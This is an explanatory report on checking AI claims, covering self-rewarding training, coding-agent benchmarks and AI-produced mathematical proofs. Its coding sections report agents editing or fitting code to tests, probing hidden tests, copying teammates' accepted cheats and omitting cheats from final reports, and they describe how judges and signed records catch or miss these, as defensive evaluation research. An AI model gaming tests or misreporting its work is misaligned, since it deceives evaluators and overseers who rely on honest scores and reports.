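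When a model is trained to agree with the majority vote among its own answers, a tool or a person can provide an outside check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a tool to check answers, so that a popular but wrong one can lose the vote. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested buying true answers for some of the questions on which the vote was wrong. The best way of choosing those questions substantially reduced collapse, but it required knowing the true answers in advance. A developer who could buy only some of the answers would have to guess which votes were wrong.

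Sometimes the model can do the checking itself. He et al. used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged whether its own solutions were correct, and training on these verdicts worked much better than training on confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, as the model found wrong solutions that its own check accepted, but their accuracy later recovered. He et al. count this as an external reward, although the grader is still the model. Self-checking probably worked here because a Countdown solution is much easier to check than to find.

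### Training on self-written text

A related loss occurs when models learn to imitate text that earlier models wrote, even without rewards. Suppose one human sentence in a thousand contains a certain word, and a first model reproduces that rate exactly. If a second model learns only from 1,000 of the first model's sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. In that case the second model can't learn the word, and neither can any model trained only on the second model's text. Over several generations, rare words, facts and styles disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. It differs from the collapse under self-given rewards, which can happen within a single training run.

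Keeping human text in the training mix limits the loss, because each new model can still learn what its predecessor left out. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers add generated text to the real data instead of replacing the real data. Shafayat and colleagues mention such mixing among the known remedies, but say it is unclear how far findings about imitation apply to training by reward.

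## Coding agents scored by tests they can reach

Most scores for coding agents come from the kind of automatic tests programmers use to check software. Each test runs the agent's code on an input and compares the result with the expected one. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, one test might require "yes" for 7 and another "no" for 8. The agent completes the task only if its code passes every test.

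Unlike the rewards that a model gives itself in training, the results of tests written by somebody else don't depend on the agent's opinion of its work. But a function can pass those tests without working. An agent that can edit the tests can change an expected answer to match its own mistake. If the tests only check whether 7 and 8 are prime, an agent that can read them can write a function that is right only for those two numbers. An agent that can't see them might still pass with a function that calls every odd number prime.

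### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

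METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs the model tried to get information about hidden tests, and in another task it obtained source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts such runs:

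| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

In an invented example, an agent attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is about eight hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

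Counting the cheating runs as failures means assuming that the model would have failed them all without cheating, and counting them as successes means assuming that it would have solved them all. Discarding them means assuming that it would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

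Even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. It could also be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Readers of any published coding score need to know how the evaluator looked for cheating, how much it found and how it scored those attempts. The scoring rule hardly matters for a model that rarely cheats, but here it changed the result by a factor of about 24. Transformer puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but that ranking holds only if cheating counts as failure.

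METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of rival models, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

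### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR had to decide case by case which runs were cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided most of this work by giving agents tasks they can't complete honestly. They took short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, one function should find two numbers of a certain kind between 10 and 20, but the altered test requires three. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input. Agents are told to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any pass counts as a violation.

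OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

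A pass doesn't quite prove that an agent cheated. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, a few agents still passed, apparently because their code was flexible enough to handle unexpected tests. This was rare enough to have little effect on the main results.

*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* objects that contradictory tasks show how models respond to bad specifications, not to real challenges. It reports that models also exploit the scoring on realistic tasks, where they must make existing software run faster. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for this behaviour, found explicit gaming by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Agents therefore cheat on solvable tasks too, but a cheating rate from impossible tasks can't be applied directly to an ordinary benchmark, where agents can solve most problems honestly. If an agent solved 80%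 of an ordinary benchmark honestly and passed half of the rest by cheating, it would score 90%, and one in nine of its passes would be false.

### What one sentence can change

Small changes to the instructions had large effects in ImpossibleBench and in three studies from autumn 2026. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on ImpossibleBench's short problems. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) introduced 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicts the task description. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used similar problems with 20,111 agents, many of them working in teams.

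| Model and study | Change to the instructions | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Zhong and colleagues) | Stop and report faulty tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3 (Zhong and colleagues) | Stop and report faulty tests | over 85% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Ghosh) | An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 37% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Ghosh) | Don't write special code for the tests | 37% | 2% |
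| Seven models (Ozer and Nti) | The description takes priority over the tests | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Vaid) | Code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 6% | 44% |

Some of this "cheating" may have been a choice between conflicting instructions. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench tells agents to follow the description and to pass all the tests, but they can't do both. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the description, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added a sentence that resolved the conflict and said that reporting it was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. The 56% comes from all 840 earlier runs, which included some conditions they didn't repeat.

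The agents' final reports are harder to excuse, because an agent that sincerely thought the tests had priority could have said so. Two judge models found that the agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating runs but explained it clearly in only 30% of the final reports. A model's stated intentions were also a poor guide to its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about work, but it cheated in 86% of the coding runs.

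The studies also reported different cheating rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It cheated on 39 of 90 one-off problems in Ghosh's study and in none of Ozer and Nti's 120 runs. Ghosh's problems were harder and the instructions were different, so either could be the reason. A cheating rate describes a model on particular tasks with particular instructions, so a buyer can't assume it will be the same elsewhere.

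Letting agents end a task by asking for human help also reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

When agents work in a team, a faulty test that accepts one agent's cheat can lead others to cheat too. Vaid let agents see their teammates' submissions, labeled to show which ones the tests had accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated, so a rejected cheat can still influence agents who can read it. Behavior again depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

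### Sakana's hundredfold speed-up

An early public example came from the Japanese startup Sakana AI in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips, and an automatic evaluation checked and timed them. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models.

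Outside users tried the code within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, said the code had a subtle bug. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. That claim is narrower than Kowatek's that the system "didn't work", since other results may have been genuine.

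Sakana apologised and, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, said that it had made the evaluation more robust and was revising its paper and results. Sakana had relied on its own evaluation and had little reason to suspect a fault when the result was so good. Outsiders could find the error quickly because they could run and time the kernels themselves.

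### Outside tests that are wrong

A test can give the wrong result even when the agent can't influence it. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in 2024, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and never sees the tests that determine its score.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

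- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If no honest solution could pass those 82, an honest score could reach at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so faulty tests would account for much of the gap between that score and 100%.

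Faulty tests can also reveal leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of original fixes, and Opus reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Such tests reward memory over skill, because a model that remembers the original fix can use the function name the tests require, while a model that solves the problem independently will probably choose another name and fail.

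OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline marked 200 tasks as broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, marked 249. Some faults can make a model look worse, but weak tests can make it look better by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

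The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In both reviews, 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks, not counting those with weak tests, had faults that mostly made them harder to pass honestly. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most 77%. The best model must therefore have passed some of them, either by guessing what the tests required or by having the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

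OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming failures on the tests. But an outside audit supports its main finding. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, which is close to OpenAI's share excluding weak tests.

### Hiding the tests, moving them, or checking by hand

Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Tests often include requirements that the task description leaves out. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on the original tasks. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing code that fits only the test cases it has read.

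Another option is to show the agent some tests and score it on others. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* takes this approach with agents that optimise code, including kernels like Sakana's, and compares their visible scores with their results on hidden tasks. Hidden tests still have to be correct and new to the model. SWE-bench Verified hid its tests from the start, but many of them rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the fixes in training.

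Running the tests on a separate machine protects the verdict from tampering. This is particularly important for agents because they often have flexible tools, such as code execution or internet access, according to NIST, the American standards agency. After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main aim seemed to be to learn how their scorer worked.

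After the agent's environment shuts down, Ghosh's system copies the finished code and runs hidden checks on the copy. It also keeps a signed record of the agent's actions where the agent can't change it. In a scripted demonstration, altering the agent's own transcript hid two actions from a simple keyword-based judge, but both remained in the signed record. Sonnet 5.5 never tampered with its transcript in 40 trial runs, so the demonstration shows that the record can expose tampering but doesn't measure how often agents do it.

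Running the tests on a separate machine does not catch code written to fit them, because such code passes on any machine. All 55 cheats in Ghosh's main study were of this kind. Fixed rules applied to the outside record caught only 27, while a judge model caught all 55. The judge was Sonnet 5.5, which had also written most of the cheating code, so it did better than one might expect from the evidence on self-preference. But these cheats were obvious, and the agents admitted every one when asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

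Neither result is likely to hold everywhere. Ozer and Nti's agents had to submit a report in every run, and most that cheated still didn't explain the conflict clearly. In ImpossibleBench, judge models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. One judge accepted an agent's claim that it had kept outdated behaviour for "backward compatibility", although the task was to replace that behaviour.

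People can check a sample of the results instead. If 5% of an agent's passes are false, a random sample of 59 passes has a 95% chance of including at least one false pass. The sample has to include passes, because checking failures can reveal tests that are too strict but not cheats that succeeded. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so it provides little evidence of how many tests were too lenient.

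Human reviewers also miss faults. Before SWE-bench Verified came out, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove those with bad tests, but the 82 such problems that OpenAI later found had passed that review.

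## Mathematical claims: examiners, the literature and proof checkers

A correct mathematical proof covers every case and stays correct forever, whereas a software test tries a program on only a few inputs. Correctness should therefore be easier to settle in mathematics than in any other field. But the claim that an AI has solved a famous open problem also requires that the proof solves that problem and not an easier one, that nobody had solved it before, and that the AI did the work. Different outside sources settle different parts of the claim.

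| Source | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert examiners | Whether a written proof is correct and complete | How the agent produced it |
| Published literature | Whether someone had already solved the problem | Whether a new proof is correct |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal statement has been proved | Whether that statement matches the announcement |

### Two gold medals, one official

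The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each. Official markers, called coordinators, score the proofs using a shared marking scheme.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's Olympiad problems, for 35 points out of 42. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists mark each proof separately, and they agreed on the scores. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35 points. The official coordinators had marked DeepMind's answers.

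A score of 35 was exactly the minimum for gold. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking scheme, since losing one point would have meant silver. He was criticising a competitor, but his arithmetic is right. If each of the five proofs had a 5% chance of losing a point under the official coordinators that the medallists had awarded, the chance of still getting gold would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone could check them for mistakes, but outsiders would find it harder to judge how many points a coordinator would have deducted for a small gap.

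Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed DeepMind's score but said the organisers couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether people had helped. The coordinators' verdict therefore covers only the written solutions. The organisers had asked companies to delay their announcements so that the pupils would get the attention. DeepMind waited for permission. OpenAI, which hadn't arranged its test with the organisers, said it had understood that the request applied only until the closing ceremony.

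Coordinators know how to solve the problems they mark. Research problems rarely come with solutions, but First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used ten that its authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review".

### Ten solved problems that someone had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved questions, and Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them on erdosproblems.com. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems from Erdős's collection and had partial results on another eleven. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom objected right away, because "open" on his site means only that he doesn't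 know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed, and the OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts about the claim.

Examiners or a proof checker might not have caught this mistake, because the solutions could be correct. The error was in calling the problems "previously unsolved", and the papers that GPT-5 had found contained the evidence against that. OpenAI's researchers had treated Bloom's list as a resolution source for whether a problem was unsolved, but it recorded only what Bloom knew.

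The literature can refute a claim of novelty quickly, since one earlier paper is enough. Confirming novelty is harder, because a search that finds nothing may have missed a relevant paper, particularly if its author used different terminology. Partial overlap also takes longer to assess. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Experts spent days reviewing nearly 250 pages, and some told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI's press release had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. The experts' criticism doesn't mean that the results were already known, as those in the Erdős posts were.

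By then an AI system had also made progress on Erdős's question of how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but squashing the square until one diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Mathematicians had long assumed that for large *n* no arrangement does much better than a square grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this assumption, although the exact maximum remains unknown. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, mathematicians from several institutions reviewed the proof, nine of them wrote a companion paper, and Bloom was among those who verified it. The site is a weak source for the mathematics, but its comparison with the previous October is useful because this time outsiders had examined the argument as well as the announcement.

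### How Lean accepts a proof

Expert review doesn't scale to an agent that can write hundreds of proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues therefore have language models write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Most AI developers use Lean for this.

A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof. For example, a file might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It first defines an even number as one that equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. In the proof, the two numbers are 2*k* and 2*m*, and their sum is even because it is twice the whole number *k* + *m*. Lean must then check that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which follows from rules of arithmetic that its library derives from a few basic axioms.

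A small program called the kernel checks every step against these rules and confirms that the last one yields the stated theorem. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. The agent may have made thousands of bad guesses, but the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, however confident the agent was.

The two obvious ways to game Lean's proof check are to write the keyword "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step, and to add the desired conclusion as a new axiom. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

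### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel compares the proof with the formal statement, but it has nothing to compare the formal statement with. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone formalises it like this:

For every number *n*, there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *n*, with *p* − *q* ≤ 2.

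This statement is subtly wrong because it doesn't require *p* to be the larger prime. If *n* is 100, the primes 101 and 107 qualify, because 101 − 107 is −6. The statement therefore follows from the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, but the proof wouldn't establish anything about twin primes.

Even without trying to cheat, an agent that works through thousands of formal statements will tend to solve the ones with such slips, because they are often easier than the problems their writers intended. A slip that makes a statement false or harder attracts less attention, because it looks like another problem the agent couldn't solve.

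It therefore matters who writes the formal statement. For the ten results of August 2026, the model that had found the arguments also formalised them. If it had misunderstood a problem, it could have written the misunderstanding into the Lean file and then proved that statement correctly. Having the same model do both brings back self-grading in the one part of the process that the kernel can't check. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, people still have to check that the Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

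### Navier–Stokes with a push

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem statement, which allows four routes to the prize, labelled A to D. In C and D, a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

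On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest reaches infinite speed while a smooth force acts on it.

OpenAI's target was the official statement, which it hadn't written itself, but the Lean translation had to keep the requirement that the force be smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose methods the proof builds on, had already produced infinite speeds in such equations using less smooth forces, so the problem would have been much easier without that requirement.

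Even a faithful translation leaves open whether the official wording captures what people care about. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave the outside force out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference. This method depends on the force, so some may regard the problem as solved only through a loophole. That is a fair description of the result's significance, but Fefferman's statement explicitly allows a force, and he told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

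The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that, under the institute's rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and have won general acceptance before the institute considers it. A solution announced in September 2026 therefore couldn't qualify before autumn 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

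A Lean proof doesn't show who deserves credit for a result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related equations with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of it, but at first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Only OpenAI has the records needed to check whether the work leaked, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

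### The code and the paper

OpenAI released a written proof as well as the Lean code, and readers might reasonably assume that checking one also checks the other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why it doesn't. They began with a school-level example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The claim is true, because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. That factorization gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. The model used the correct factors without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

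They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The nearest results in the code need *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues also report that a chatbot agreed with their concern about the lemma. This adds little because their question suggested the answer, but the mismatch is clear from the two formulas.

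None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. The function in the lemma is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and using one more may not change the final result. Anders Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem has support from Lean, but human reviewers still need to check the paper as they would any other.

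Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully, but a competent person can still check one particular statement, which may be only a few lines long.

### Who vouches for the statement

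The best example of such a check concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which is more code than anyone can read. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its mathematical library, examined the statement and the proof and certified both as correct the next day. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement, but the newspaper's other explainer quotes the certificate.

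Both organisations want Lean to succeed, so they aren't entirely disinterested. But they have no part in Claude's proof, and they risk their reputations if they certify a faulty statement. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the argument, but this doesn't weaken the certificate, because the kernel can check a proof that nobody understands.

On the same day, he and Buckmaster published a 79-page paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speed without any outside force. That would close the loophole in OpenAI's result. But they hadn't released a numerical data file that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

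In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. This is part of another Clay problem. The company kept the 1,147-page written proof private and convened five outside physicists to assess it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

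Peter Woit of Columbia University disputed the description once the code was public. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution, unless further techniques establish properties of the resulting theory. He argues that OpenAI proved this weak kind of existence. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone", but a result can be important without meeting the official conditions. Woit is one critic, and a hostile one, but his objection can be checked against the official text. If he is right, the press release would be misleading about what the proof achieves even if the five physicists confirmed that the code proves what OpenAI's proof says. The physicists released the remaining material in late November, and Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes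 their assessments as mainly checks that the code agrees with the written claims.

### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most of them by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the collection's own records, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. That is about 156 results if each group has one main result. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it also warned that some of the unformalised results could contain problems, and promised to keep earlier versions public when it corrected them.

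OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with faults is probably higher, because these are only the faults found almost immediately.

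Reports differ on who found the faults. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae says experts had spotted the error that led to the withdrawals. If OpenAI's audit found the error within hours of publication, the company could have run that audit before publishing.

Experts have been cautious about the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the part without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

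Some manuscripts are too badly written for examiners to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". That reply is weak evidence, since a less capable model may reject a correct proof that it can't follow. Even if all 722 papers were readable, an expert refereeing one a week would need almost 14 years to get through them. The model that produced them used about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro for an average result.

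International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant. Choosing the apparent successes from many attempts makes an internal check less reliable than it sounds. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model wrote 400 correct proofs and 3,600 wrong ones, and the company's reviewers caught 98% of the wrong ones. The other 72 would pass, and about 15% of the published results would be false. A Lean proof removes most of this risk if the formal statement is right.

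Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this and hasn't published the prompts. If the model did choose a question, write its formal statement and prove it, Lean could still confirm the proof, but there would be no earlier statement by anyone else to compare with the model's statement.

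## Company and agent reports on research and productivity

AI companies claim that a research paper is worth publishing or that a team now works twice as fast. No program can confirm such claims the way a proof checker confirms a theorem, and the companies themselves usually hold the records needed to test them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

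### Research graded by people who had already done it

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers and used graders who knew the answers. Researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it started with.

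An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate computing budget, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets that were synthetic or picked by hand, dropped them within hours, and presented the failures as findings. The tables agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who had worked on that question, called this "a huge leap". Both papers were also hard to read and longer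 than the conference allows.

Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but it was still too generous. It mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight in their final reports.

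This doesn't show whether the reviewing agent recognises good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done just as well.

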